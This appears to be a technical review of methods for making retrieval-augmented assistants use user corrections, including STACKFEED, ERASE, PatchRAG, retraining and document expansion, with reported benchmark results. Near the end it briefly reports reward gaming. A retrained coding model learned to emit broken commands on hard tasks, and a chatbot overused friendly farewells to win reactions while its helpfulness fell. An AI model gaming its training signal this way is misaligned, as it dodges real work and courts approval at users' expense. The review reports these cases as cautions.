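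The third test, the closest to real use, drew on the 210 comments that users of Intel's internal platform had written after marking an answer as bad. The researchers reworded 80 of the original questions about wireless technology, and FLARE retrieved relevant feedback for 76 of them, or 95%. All four misses concerned specific entries in Jira, an issue-tracking system. Yet only 61% of the answers used the feedback. In one case, a user had explained that a manufacturer used models *a* and *b* but not *c*, and the new answer still listed all three. Getting a model to act on a correction in its context is a separate problem from storing it. The paper gives no score for the original system on these 80 questions, so the 61% doesn't show that accuracy improved.

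Most test questions in all three sets were rewordings of questions that someone had already corrected, so the results show how well FLARE recalls a correction when the wording changes, but little about questions that need the same fact for another purpose. The 95% also may not hold for a much larger store, because 210 comments are easy to search.

### STACKFEED: editing the documents

Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024), in *STACKFEED*, take a different approach and change the documents themselves. Their system, built at Microsoft, treats the whole corpus as something to optimise. It looks for the version of the corpus, *K*\*, that leads to the best answers:

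*K*\* = arg max over *K* of (1/|*Q*|) · Σ *g*( *M*(*q*, Γ(*q*, *K*)), *c* )

In the formula, Γ(*q*, *K*) is the set of passages that the search finds in corpus *K* for question *q*. *M* is the language model, which answers the question using those passages. The function *g* compares its answer with the correct answer *c* and gives a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Adding up the scores for all the questions in a set *Q* and dividing by their number, |*Q*|, gives the average score. Only the documents can change, because the model and the search method stay fixed.

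Only answers to the questions in *Q* affect this score, so an edit that makes a document false or garbled doesn't lower the score unless one of those questions depends on the damaged text.

Nobody can test every possible corpus, so the software works in rounds. The researchers' main example comes from Pony, a little-used programming language whose documentation has gaps:

1. **Testing.** The assistant writes a program that compares the items in an array. The Pony compiler rejects it, because reading an item from an array can fail and Pony requires a question mark after any such call.
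2. **Assigning blame.** A component called the *critic*, which is a language model with its own prompts, explains the error and selects the retrieved documents that should have prevented it. The prompt asks for as few documents as possible and allows the answer "None" if the missing fact belongs in a new file. Here the critic selects the page on arrays.
3. **Grouping.** The critic combines similar errors into one general instruction for each document. The page on arrays therefore gets an explanation of calls that can fail, instead of a patch for a single program.
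4. **Editing.** Each document has its own editing agent, which follows the critic's instruction and can edit, add or delete chunks of text. In this case it adds a section with a worked example.
5. **Searching.** The software tests the edited corpus and scores it. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that develops promising options while sometimes trying neglected ones, to decide which version to edit next. In the main tests it went up to three edits deep, with up to three alternatives at each step, and kept the best-scoring version.

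Kirtania, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with two newer models in the conference version of the paper. Besides Pony, they used programming questions about altered versions of two Python libraries, SciPy and TensorFlow, with documentation that still described the originals. A fourth set of questions covered facts in the news that had changed. They compared STACKFEED with the unedited documents and with PromptAgent-E, which adapts an earlier method and optimises each document separately, without a shared critic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions held back from training.

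| Model | Documents | Pony | SciPy | TensorFlow | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unedited | 30.0 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| | PromptAgent-E | 32.2 | 53.4 | 47.8 | 28.8 |
| | STACKFEED | 37.0 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | Unedited | 31.4 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| | PromptAgent-E | 34.2 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| | STACKFEED | 42.3 | 61.6 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Unedited | 35.4 | 53.4 | 34.6 | 30.9 |
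| | PromptAgent-E | 36.1 | 56.0 | 50.3 | 31.3 |
| | STACKFEED | 45.6 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 43.0 |

STACKFEED did best in every column with every model, but the test sets were small, with 45 questions for Pony, 98 for SciPy, 26 for TensorFlow and 60 for news. The ten-point gain on Pony with GPT-4.1 therefore amounts to four or five questions.

PromptAgent-E's mistakes show why it matters to identify which document needs correcting. It added notes on line searches and the normal distribution to a page about sparse matrices, because the search had returned that page for questions about those functions. The notes may have been correct, but they didn't belong on that page and made it harder to follow.

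Much of the feedback had no lasting effect. After the edits, Kirtania and colleagues tested the system on the training questions, which had produced the feedback. With GPT-4.1, it answered 13% correctly for Pony, 41% for SciPy, 52% for TensorFlow and 19% for news. Gupta and colleagues saw similarly low figures with GPT-4 Turbo and suggest that the search returned poor passages or that too few questions related to each document. The news figure is puzzling because the training and test questions came from the same pool, yet the system answered 43% of the test questions correctly.

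Gupta and colleagues also had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each edit fitted the theme of its document. Edits to programming documentation averaged between 3.7 and 4.7. Edits to news articles averaged 2.33 with GPT-4o and 1 with the other two models. They say low scores are natural when facts change, and give the example of an article on a king's coronation that loses coherence when an editor adds the coronation of a new king.

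Editing a dated document can harm its accuracy as well as its style. An article about a coronation remains a true account of that event after the next king takes over. The only problem is that a model may take it as a description of the present. Rewriting the article creates a version that nobody published and removes evidence of what was true at the time. The same applies to meeting minutes, release notes and old support tickets.

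STACKFEED also depends on a kind of feedback that users rarely give. In these experiments, the feedback came from compilers, program tests and known answers. Gupta and colleagues assume an expert who notices a wrong answer, works out whether the documents, the search or the model caused it, and supplies the correct answer. The method also needs a set of questions with this feedback to score each new version of the corpus. On Pony with GPT-4.1, a single round of edits raised accuracy only from 35.4% to 36.1%. Always continuing from the best-scoring version raised it to 41.3%, and the full tree search raised it to 45.6%. Most of the gain came from trying many edits and testing them. A customer who writes that the refund period is now 14 days provides one unverified fact and nothing to test the edits against.

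In another experiment, Kirtania and colleagues used STACKFEED to improve a guide for an agent that upgrades software from Java 8 to Java 21. The guide began with 47 short entries on common problems. STACKFEED added 15 entries, expanded 23 and corrected 9. The share of successful upgrades rose from 43.7% to 46.1% with GPT-4o and from 58.8% to 61.7% with GPT-4.1. Although STACKFEED could rewrite any part of the guide, most of its changes added material.

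### ERASE: editing facts instead of documents

Both versions of the STACKFEED paper support editing by citing Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*. Their system, ERASE, also edits stored text, but that text consists of short factual statements that a language model has extracted from documents. The original articles stay as they were. When a new article arrives, ERASE updates its store in three steps:

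1. **Retrieving.** The software finds the stored facts most similar to the new article.
2. **Updating.** A language model decides whether the article supports each fact, leaves it unaffected or makes it false. It then tries to rewrite the false ones as true statements.
3. **Adding.** The model extracts new facts from the article and stores them.

If the store contains "Mary and Bob work at UPS" and a new text reports that UPS has fired Mary, the model can rewrite the fact as "Bob works at UPS." Deleting the original fact would also remove the record of where Bob works. Each fact also has a history, a list of dates on which it was known to be true or false, so the assistant can use a superseded fact to answer a question about the past. But a rewritten fact replaces the old entry and starts a new history.

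The fairest way to measure what editing adds is to compare a system that edits facts with one that extracts them in the same way but never changes them. The version that Li, Liu and colleagues published in 2025 includes this comparison for simulated conversations between two people whose jobs, hobbies and relationships change. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers with two open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-8B, when the conversation stated every change directly.

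| How often the answer had changed | Model | Ordinary passages | Facts, only added | Facts, added and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Mixtral | 86.0 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| | Llama | 84.4 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| Once | Mixtral | 56.7 | 51.5 | 59.1 |
| | Llama | 57.8 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| Twice or more | Mixtral | 50.9 | 52.7 | 57.9 |
| | Llama | 55.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

Editing raised scores by about three to eight points where facts had changed. Where nothing had changed, ERASE did slightly worse than ordinary passages, mostly because extracting facts sometimes distorted them. On a stream of real news articles, it ended about 13 points ahead of ordinary passages with Mixtral and 6 points ahead with Llama. It was also better at recalling what had been true at the start of the stream, at 64.8% correct against 58.2%. A system can therefore update its facts and still recall the old ones, provided that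 it stores dates.

Editing made little difference when a change had unstated consequences. If Bob leaves Microsoft for Google, for example, his coworkers change too, even if nobody mentions them. After one change of this kind, Mixtral's accuracy was 20.1% with editing and 18.0% without, and Llama's was 26.5% and 26.4%. Li and colleagues found that the search often missed facts that needed changing, and that the models struggled to reason about them. Failure to find old facts was also the most common cause of error in a sample of wrong answers to the news questions. Current models presumably reason better, but they still couldn't update a fact that the search failed to find.

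ERASE uses more computation when a fact arrives so that fewer conflicting facts remain when someone asks a question. Adding and updating one piece of conversation took about 42,000 tokens with Mixtral, compared with 1,700 for answering a question. This tradeoff is reasonable for a busy assistant because users ask far more questions than they submit corrections.

The results support keeping stored facts consistent, but they provide little evidence on whether to edit a company's original documents. An operator could apply the same method to correction records and leave the documents unchanged. The records would then agree with each other, but an outdated document could still contradict them.

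### A separate store without user feedback

A store of short passages can also improve answers when nobody has reported a mistake. *WRITEBACK-RAG* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds one from questions with known answers. It finds training questions that the model answers better with retrieved documents than without them. It then tests each document alone and keeps the useful ones, which a language model condenses into a passage of about 70 to 90 tokens. To answer a question, it searches the new passages and the original corpus separately, then merges the results into a list of five.

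Lu and colleagues tested this in 48 combinations of retrieval methods, question sets and models. Scores improved in all of them, by an average of 2.14 points. Passages built with one retrieval method also helped a second method about as much as the second method's own passages did, so a store like this may remain useful after an operator changes the search software.

WriteBack-RAG keeps its new passages in a separate index so that the original corpus stays unchanged and an operator can replace or roll back the additions without rebuilding the main index. Both reasons apply equally to user corrections. But WriteBack-RAG only rearranges information already in the corpus, so it can't supply a missing fact, such as a new refund period. It also can't delete an old passage or resolve a contradiction, and the model that condenses documents may add unsupported details. Its results are good evidence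 that short, focused passages help, but they don't show that an assistant will use a correct passage over an outdated one.

### Choosing between adding and editing

The main argument for editing is that it removes the wrong claim. If a policy page gives the refund period as 30 days and a separate record corrects it to 14, the search may return both, and the model could use either figure. If the search returns only the page, the correction has no effect. Deleting the whole page isn't a good alternative because, as Kirtania and colleagues point out, other parts may still be useful.

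This argument is weaker if the old claim appears in several places. The 30-day period might also be in a list of common questions, an order confirmation and the terms for gift cards. STACKFEED's critic looks at the documents retrieved for a failed question and tries to change as few as possible, so it could fix the policy page and leave the other three. An operator might then believe the error is gone, although the assistant could still retrieve the old period when another customer asks.

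Hazoom and colleagues chose separate records partly because the documents belong to their customers, who treat them as the authoritative source. They also argue that feedback usually concerns one detail of a larger topic, and that changing one sentence can break a procedure. Suppose the refund page tells customers to use an online form for the first 20 days and to phone from day 21 to day 30. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" at the top would contradict those instructions. An automated system that checks only the question about the refund period might miss the contradiction, which a good editor would notice.

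An edit is also harder to undo than a new record, because the operator has to find the old wording and restore it without losing later changes. If the assistant searches a copy of documents kept elsewhere, the next import may overwrite the edit.

None of these papers compares the three designs on the same set of user corrections. Hazoom and colleagues used a plain record as the closest equivalent to earlier systems, including STACKFEED, but a plain record omits the document editing that distinguishes STACKFEED from their own approach. Li and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that editing works better than only adding, but their evidence comes from extracted facts and older models.

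The better choice probably depends on what was wrong. If the corpus lacked a fact, as with Pony's missing explanation, editing offers little advantage because a separate record has no old claim to compete with. If a document is historical, the operator should leave it unchanged and add a dated record. Editing is most attractive for reference documentation that the operator owns and can test. STACKFEED's edits were also most coherent on this kind of documentation.

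An operator can use both approaches when a policy page still in use is out of date. If the refund period has changed, for example, the operator can add a record of the new period straight away and ask the page's owner to correct the page. Once the page is correct, someone needs to remove the record, or it will be out of date when the policy next changes.

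## How quickly and how far a stored correction takes effect

After an operator stores a record that the refund period is 14 days, customers may start getting the right answer within seconds or only after weeks. The record may help everyone who asks about refunds, or just the people who phrase the question as the first customer did. Bang and colleagues proposed measures of both the delay and the range of questions corrected in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (April 2026).

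### Two measures that ordinary accuracy hides

*Correction lag* is the time between the feedback and the first answers that reflect it. Bang and colleagues define it a little more strictly, as the time until the system gives corrected answers consistently. *Post-feedback performance* is the system's accuracy on differently worded questions that need the same correction, measured after the system has taken in the feedback. If a customer corrected the answer to "What is your refund period?", a suitable test question would be "How long do I have to change my mind about a purchase?"

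Researchers usually test a RAG system on a fixed set of questions and report the share it answers correctly. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly but misses all ten differently worded questions that depend on the refund period. A perfect correction would raise its accuracy from 90% to 91%, while one that works for only two of the ten would raise it to 90.2%, and few people would notice the difference. The final score is also the same whether the correction took effect in a minute or a month, although at ten refund questions a day, a month's delay would mean about 300 wrong answers to customers.

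According to *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026), research on keeping models up to date too often ranks methods by one final score under one configuration. The paper reports a case in which the better of two methods depended on the model and the wording of the questions.

### How PatchRAG finds a correction

Bang and colleagues built a deliberately simple system, PatchRAG, to show that a correction can take effect without training. Each item in its memory holds a question, the corrected answer and a passage of supporting evidence. When a new question arrives, the software gives every item a score:

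*S* = λ · sim(new question, old question) + (1 − λ) · sim(new question, evidence)

Here sim is cosine similarity, which compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old question counts. The software then puts the best-scoring items into the context. The published prompt has room for five old questions with their answers, followed by the supporting passages and the new question.

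Suppose a customer asks, "Can I get my money back after three weeks?" The memory holds the correction about the refund period and another about how long a refund takes to reach a bank account. The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Stored item | Similarity to old question | Similarity to evidence | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund period (the right one) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
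| Bank transfer time | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

At λ = 0, the software compares the new question only with the evidence, as an ordinary RAG search does, and ranks the wrong item first. The right item ranks above it once λ exceeds 0.4. At λ = 1, the software compares the new question only with the old one, as in the store of user comments that Intel built for its internal platform.

Bang and colleagues used λ = 0.5 throughout their main tests. In a side test, searching by evidence alone gained almost nothing from new feedback, probably because the evidence was already in the corpus and the new item ranked no higher than the passage it cited. Searching by question alone gained 21.0 points but started lower than the combined score.

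### What the test found

The main experiment used Llama-3 8B, a small open model, and three public sets of questions with answers in Wikipedia. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from two articles. To imitate a system already in use, Bang and colleagues first filled the memory with questions and answers that Llama-3 8B had written from the documents, about 150,000 of them for TriviaQA. They measured accuracy, added expert feedback all at once, and measured again. GPT-4 stood in for the expert, rewording each test question and answering the reworded version from the relevant evidence.

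The main baseline was RAFT, which fine-tunes a model to answer from a mixture of relevant and distracting documents. Bang and colleagues trained it for one pass through the data with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Golden-only is a second fine-tuning baseline. Scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly, except on HotpotQA, where answers get partial credit for overlapping words.

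| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-only | 35.3 → 40.2 | 75.5 → 80.0 | 43.7 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 56.1 |
| RAFT | 36.4 → 41.9 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 44.6 → 49.4 | 52.5 → 57.3 |
| PatchRAG | 36.2 → 49.8 | 76.8 → 83.9 | 44.8 → 53.2 | 52.6 → 62.3 |

PatchRAG gained about twice as much as RAFT. It also answered at about the same speed, taking 475 milliseconds per question against RAFT's 483.

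Bang and colleagues then tried to reduce the fine-tuned systems' lag by cutting their training to as little as about 5% of the usual steps. On TriviaQA, post-feedback performance fell sharply as training got shorter, and even the shortest runs took longer than adding an item to PatchRAG's memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls such brief updates underexplored but important, since a deployed system would have to adapt under similar limits.

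Much of PatchRAG's advantage came from finding better evidence. On Natural Questions, a standard RAG system scored 28.7. Ranking by *S* raised this to 45.6 before any stored answers went into the prompt, and adding the answers raised it to 49.8. The other two sets followed the same pattern. The stored question helped the system find a Wikipedia passage that already contained the answer. But a company's documents may not mention the new refund period, in which case the assistant can get it only from the text of the correction.

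The gain from feedback depended heavily on the search method. Feedback raised the average by only 1.3 points, from 43.9 to 45.2, with BM25, the keyword method, but by 9.6 and 9.7 points with two embedding methods, DPR and bge-m3. However, Bang and colleagues had chosen rewordings that shared few words with the test questions, which puts keyword search at a disadvantage. Keyword search would presumably do better with customers who paste in an error code or a product name.

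### When the feedback is wrong, vague or contradictory

Bang and colleagues also tested PatchRAG with worse feedback. They first replaced the correct evidence with the passage the search ranked highest, and kept that change in all later tests. Then they made a quarter, half or three quarters of the answers wrong, left the answers blank, put them inside long explanations, or stored a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The first row below gives the scores before any expert feedback.

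| Feedback | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from the expert | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 | 52.6 |
| Correct answers and evidence | 49.8 | 83.9 | 53.2 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers, retrieved evidence | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| 25% wrong answers | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| 50% wrong answers | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 | 54.9 |
| 75% wrong answers | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 | 48.2 |
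| Blank answers | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Vague answers | 34.7 | 77.5 | 39.8 | 50.7 |
| Conflicting answers | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 | 54.8 |

PatchRAG performed well even when a quarter of the stored answers were wrong, which is encouraging because operators will never get perfect feedback. With three quarters wrong, it still did far better than a model that only copied the stored answers could have, so Llama-3 must often have relied on the evidence or its own weights instead.

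Compared with no expert feedback (the first row), however, the system did worse with blank and vague feedback on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and with conflicting answers on HotpotQA. The blank items presumably took up context space that useful ones would have filled. Comments such as "not helpful" are therefore worth filtering out before storage, even though they contain no false statement.

Conflicting stored answers did about as much damage as making half the answers wrong. The model apparently had no good way to choose the correct one, so somebody has to reconcile them beforehand.

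### Does retrieval beat retraining?

PatchRAG did outperform RAFT, but the test favored retrieval in several ways. Every test question had its own correction in memory, written as a rewording of the question. When Hazoom and colleagues added plain correction records to their customers' corpora, the search found the right record for 64.1% of questions that a model had reworded, but for only 52.3% of real past questions on the same points.

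The feedback in the main test also included complete answers and the correct evidence, which customers seldom supply. Bang and colleagues took one snapshot before the feedback and one after it. They say that unresolved conflicts may build up as a memory grows, which a single snapshot can't show.

The lag measurements also leave out some of the waiting. Bang and colleagues stopped timing when the updated system was ready for another question, without checking that it now answered correctly, and nobody had to write or approve the feedback. At Hazoom and colleagues' company, software takes an average of 12.9 seconds to produce a plain record, or 111.2 seconds if it also tests and rewrites the record to make it easier to find. Unless the customer has chosen automatic publication, the record then waits for the customer's administrator to approve it, which could take two weeks if the administrator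 is on holiday.

Some companies have made retraining much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and collect the data for the next training step. Meta's method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* is slower and requires 256 high-end processors.

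| What changes | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correction record | 12.9 seconds | Writing the record, without approval |
| Tested and rewritten record | 111.2 seconds | Writing and testing the record, without approval |
| Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Releasing a version and collecting data on it |
| Composer | About 5 hours | Collecting data, training, testing and release |
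| Meta's chatbot | 1 to 2 days | Training only |

Although a new version of Composer comes out every five hours, a single correction may not take effect that quickly. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions, and Jackson and colleagues write that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches. One customer's comment about a refund period would have almost no effect.

A single light LoRA run on a small model is also a weak test of what training can do with facts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compared training with context, using sentences about fictional celebrities. Gemini 1.5 Flash was fine-tuned on sentences that gave the name before the description, then asked to pick the name that fitted a description. It scored close to zero, but was nearly perfect with the same sentences in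 its context.

This supports PatchRAG's approach, but Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model write rephrasings of the original sentences and inferences from them, then adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as putting the facts in context, and better on some other tests. Generating the extra examples takes time, which lengthens the lag.

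A model can use a fact stored in its weights without a search, but the fact can still be hard to recall. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two copies of a small model identical training on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both copies could complete that sentence correctly almost every time. Given "- Capital of X:" instead, the first copy was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%. The second had earlier seen other facts in five different forms, while the first had seen them only as statements. Training the first copy four times as long on the new capitals made no difference.

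Commercial assistants have been trained on questions in many forms, so they should behave more like the second copy. But even that copy scored only 16.5% when the prompt was "X's capital is", so an operator who trains a model on a correction still has to test the correction with different wordings.

Methods for writing individual facts into weights are improving. The method in *Cortex* (2026) scored 88.9% for recovering facts after 50 successive updates, compared with 28.5% for ROME, the strongest older method. After those 50 updates, four older methods had damaged their models so badly that at least 86% of responses got stuck repeating themselves or ran to the length limit, which Cortex avoided almost entirely. However, its better variant still answered only 49.4% of questions that required combining an edited fact with other knowledge.

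*RAG or Learning?* (2026) found that most training-based methods brought no meaningful improvement when facts kept changing. LoRA did slightly better, but it worsened the model's answers to historical and commonsense questions.

Retrieval therefore keeps its practical advantages for single facts, but the size of its accuracy advantage over a carefully trained model is much less certain.

### What retraining can learn

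Retraining can improve skills as well as conversational habits. If an assistant keeps making algebra mistakes, a record of one correct solution won't help much with the next problem. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained a small Llama model on 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Simulated users said only where the error was, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The model rewrote each solution and was then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. Its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8. PatchRAG could have done little with these comments, which resemble the blank answers in its stress test.

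Style is another good use of training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a method that needs no separate reward model or ratings. It takes an answer that the model has already given and calculates, for each token,

log [ *p*(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) / *p*(token, given the conversation alone) ]

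Suppose a user asks for YES or NO only, the model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains. With the complaint in its context, the model would be less likely to add "water is wet", so those tokens get negative values, and training makes them rarer in future. If the user's next message is about something else, the values stay close to zero and the model hardly changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations. Its scores rose modestly, from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a broad knowledge test. In a separate experiment, a smaller model adapted to a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. None of these experiments tested whether a user's factual correction reached other users.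 Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't separate well-meant feedback from manipulation.

Retrieval has worked poorly for this kind of learning. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had simulated users comment on a model's work in tasks that included legal questions, academic writing and fiction, then stored the comments and tested several memory systems on new tasks. None of the three specialised systems consistently beat a plain search over the stored conversations. On tasks with short instructions and long answers, the model with no memory came out slightly ahead. A comment on one short story seldom contains anything useful for the next. The main experiments didn't include a retrained model, though, so they don't show that training would have done better.

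In Cursor's live tests, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages to the retrained Composer and kept 2.3% more of its edits in their code. But training also taught Composer at one point to issue broken commands when a task looked too hard, because the engineers were discarding cases with broken commands instead of penalizing them.

Meta's most strongly trained version earned 28% more "love" reactions, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, four times as often as before, because users tended to give "love" reactions to friendly farewells. An operator has to diagnose a pattern like this before further training can remove it.

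How long a correction stays true also affects which method is better. Suppose ten customers a day ask questions that need a correction, and all of them get a wrong answer without it. A record takes effect at once but works for only 60% of them, which leaves four wrong answers a day. Retraining takes 14 days and then works for 80%, so it leaves 140 wrong answers during the wait and two a day afterward. Both methods reach 224 wrong answers on day 56, and only after that has retraining produced fewer in total, so the record is clearly better for a refund period that changes every month.

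An operator can also store a record now and include the same fact in the next training run. But when the refund period changes again, deleting the record leaves the old period in the model's weights. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) proposes avoiding this by storing the weight changes for each piece of knowledge separately and applying them only to relevant questions. The changes then don't accumulate in the model, but each one still has no effect unless the search finds it.

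## Making a correction findable among many documents

Searches often miss stored corrections. Hazoom and colleagues wrote 100 plain records from real complaints, added them to their customers' corpora, and then repeated the exact questions behind the complaints. The search returned the new record only 67.6% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, a user could have asked the same question again and received an answer that didn't use the correction.

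*Discoverability* is whether the search returns a record for the later questions it should answer, including differently worded ones. Search researchers use a related measure called *retrievability*, which *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) defines for a document *d* as

*r*(*d*) ∝ Σ *f*(*k*, *c*), summed over all questions *q* in a set *Q*

Here *k* is the document's position in the results for question *q*, and *c* is a cutoff such as 10. In the simplest version, *f* is 1 if the document is among the top *c* results and 0 if it isn't, so the sum counts the questions that retrieve the document. A correction about the refund period should stay out of answers about passwords, so a high count isn't the goal. Discoverability counts only the questions to which the correction is relevant.

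### Why the search misses a correct record

The first reason is the number of competing documents. Hazoom and colleagues' median customer has a corpus of 450,000 documents, where a new record must rank in the top 60, or about one in 7,500, to reach the reranker. Some customers have several million documents.

Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, measured the effect of adding documents to a search system for Wyoming's transportation department. They used 32 questions with known source documents, kept those documents in the index throughout, and added others at random. As the corpus grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, the share of source documents that appeared in the top ten results fell from 97.5% to 75.0%, because the added documents were similar enough in subject to outrank them.

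The same thing happens in a corpus the size of a large company's. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested several search methods on 500 questions about a fictional company while increasing its corpus from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The questions, the relevant documents and a set of deliberately misleading ones stayed the same. Answer scores fell from 74.7 to 50.5 with BM25 keyword search and from 58.1 to 29.9 with embedding search. An agent that browsed the files with search and reading tools started highest, at 77.4, but ended at 30.7. The embedding model was small, so a better encoder might narrow the gap between the methods. Still, every method tested on the full corpus lost about a third of its score or more.

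The second reason is that a question may be worded differently from the document that answers it. The fictional company comes from *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, where Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) wrote some questions that share a moderate number of words with the source document and others that describe the same kind of thing indirectly. BM25 found 77.7% of the right documents for the first kind and 43.2% for the second. Embedding search, which is meant to handle different wording, fell from 48.6% to 24.8%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the public text used to train encoders contains few of a company's codenames and acronyms. Hazoom and colleagues trained their encoder further on data from their own field, which should help, and combined it with keyword search. The search still missed their plain records for almost half of the real questions that other users had asked about the same points.

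Some entries are also hard to find because of where their embeddings lie. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, call these *blind spots*. They took pairs of linked encyclopedia entries, such as a church and its architectural style, and checked how often a search for one placed the other in the top 50 of 800 candidates. With Contriever, a widely used embedding model, this happened about 11% of the time on average, compared with 6% for random picks. The test is harsh because linked entries are much less closely related than a question and its answer. But a simple model could predict an entry's score fairly well from its embedding alone (correlations ran from 0.64 to 0.78), so an operator could in principle flag a record as hard to find before any customer has asked about it.

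The wording of the record also affects whether it is retrieved. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of a text at a time and found that embedding models preferred short texts, texts with the key sentence at the beginning, and exact matches of names. One model failed to connect "esteban gomez" with "estevao gomes". These were mostly older models, but the practical advice is easy to follow: the record should be short, start with the corrected fact, and use the product names that customers type.

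### Adding likely questions to a record

The usual remedy for mismatched wording is *document expansion*, adding text to a document before indexing it so that more searches will match. Commonly, a language model reads the document and writes questions that the document answers. For a record of the 14-day refund period, it might add "How long do I have to send something back?" and "Can I return a gift after three weeks?" A customer who never uses the word "refund" is then more likely to find the record.

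Expansion doesn't always work. In *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023) tested eleven ways of expanding documents, questions or both, using 24 search models and 12 datasets. Expansion mostly helped weak models and hurt strong ones. On one web-search test, for example, adding generated questions to the documents raised the ranking score of DPR, an early embedding model, from 38.4 to 41.5, but lowered the score of a reranker built on Llama 2 from 73.6 to 68.2. The researchers examined 30 failures and attributed 28 to the added text, which had either diluted the relevant part of a document or introduced words that made an irrelevant document seem relevant.

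The main exception was very long questions, where the benefit came largely from rewriting the question. Many assistants rewrite or expand questions before searching, including the one that Hazoom and colleagues tested, so its results with plain records were poor despite any help from this step. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which describes a research assistant for astrophysics, reports that expanding the question significantly lowered the rank of the target when the answer was in a single paper. Expansion could also make corrections harder to find, since the answer is usually in a single document there too.

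Added questions helped Hazoom and colleagues' system a great deal, although Weller and colleagues' results suggest they should have hurt it because it has a strong reranker. One likely reason is that Weller and colleagues expanded all of the top 100 candidates for each question, whether relevant or not, while Hazoom and colleagues expanded only the one new record. The two groups also used different measures. Weller and colleagues scored the whole ranking, so an irrelevant document that moved up counted against the method. Hazoom and colleagues' main tests counted how often the new record appeared, which doesn't show whether it pushed a better record down the ranking.

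Retrieval also depends on how the questions are stored. In *Doc2Query++*, Kuo, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared adding generated questions to a document's text with keeping them in a separate index that points back to the document. In the second method, the software searches both indexes and combines the scores, much as PatchRAG does with its stored questions and evidence. On a set of financial questions, embedding search scored 0.332 without expansion, 0.322 with the questions added to the text and 0.369 with the separate index. The separate index did best on all five datasets. A single embedding has to represent everything in a text, so adding questions can make it represent the original content less precisely.

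Adding more generated questions to a document doesn't necessarily make it easier to find. Kuo and colleagues used an older question generator with keyword search, and their results improved up to about 100 questions per document, then dropped significantly. Thirty questions chosen to cover each of the document's topics did better than the best of those runs. A correction record has only one topic, which may be why Hazoom and colleagues got good results with five questions.

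### Iterative Nugget Optimization

Adding questions is guesswork unless somebody checks whether the search then finds the record. Hazoom and colleagues' method, *Iterative Nugget Optimization* (INO), makes this check with the assistant that customers use. It works as follows:

1. **First record.** The filter that selects usable feedback also writes a title and a short body.
2. **Added questions.** A language model appends five lines to the record. The first rewords the user's original question, and the other four are questions that future users might ask.
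3. **Probe questions.** A model writes three to five fresh rewordings of the original question. Together with the original, these form the test set. They stay outside the record, so a match can't come simply from finding the same sentence in both places.
4. **Trial run.** The software adds the record to the customer's corpus and puts each probe question to the assistant, with its usual prompt, tools and settings. A question passes if the search returns the record and the answer cites it.
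5. **Inspection.** For each failure, a language model receives the question, the documents that the search returned, the assistant's answer and the current record.
6. **Rewriting.** That model revises the title, body and added questions to make the record easier to find. Its instructions forbid new facts beyond the correction and the context supplied. The software replaces the old version and repeats the trial, for up to three rounds in total.

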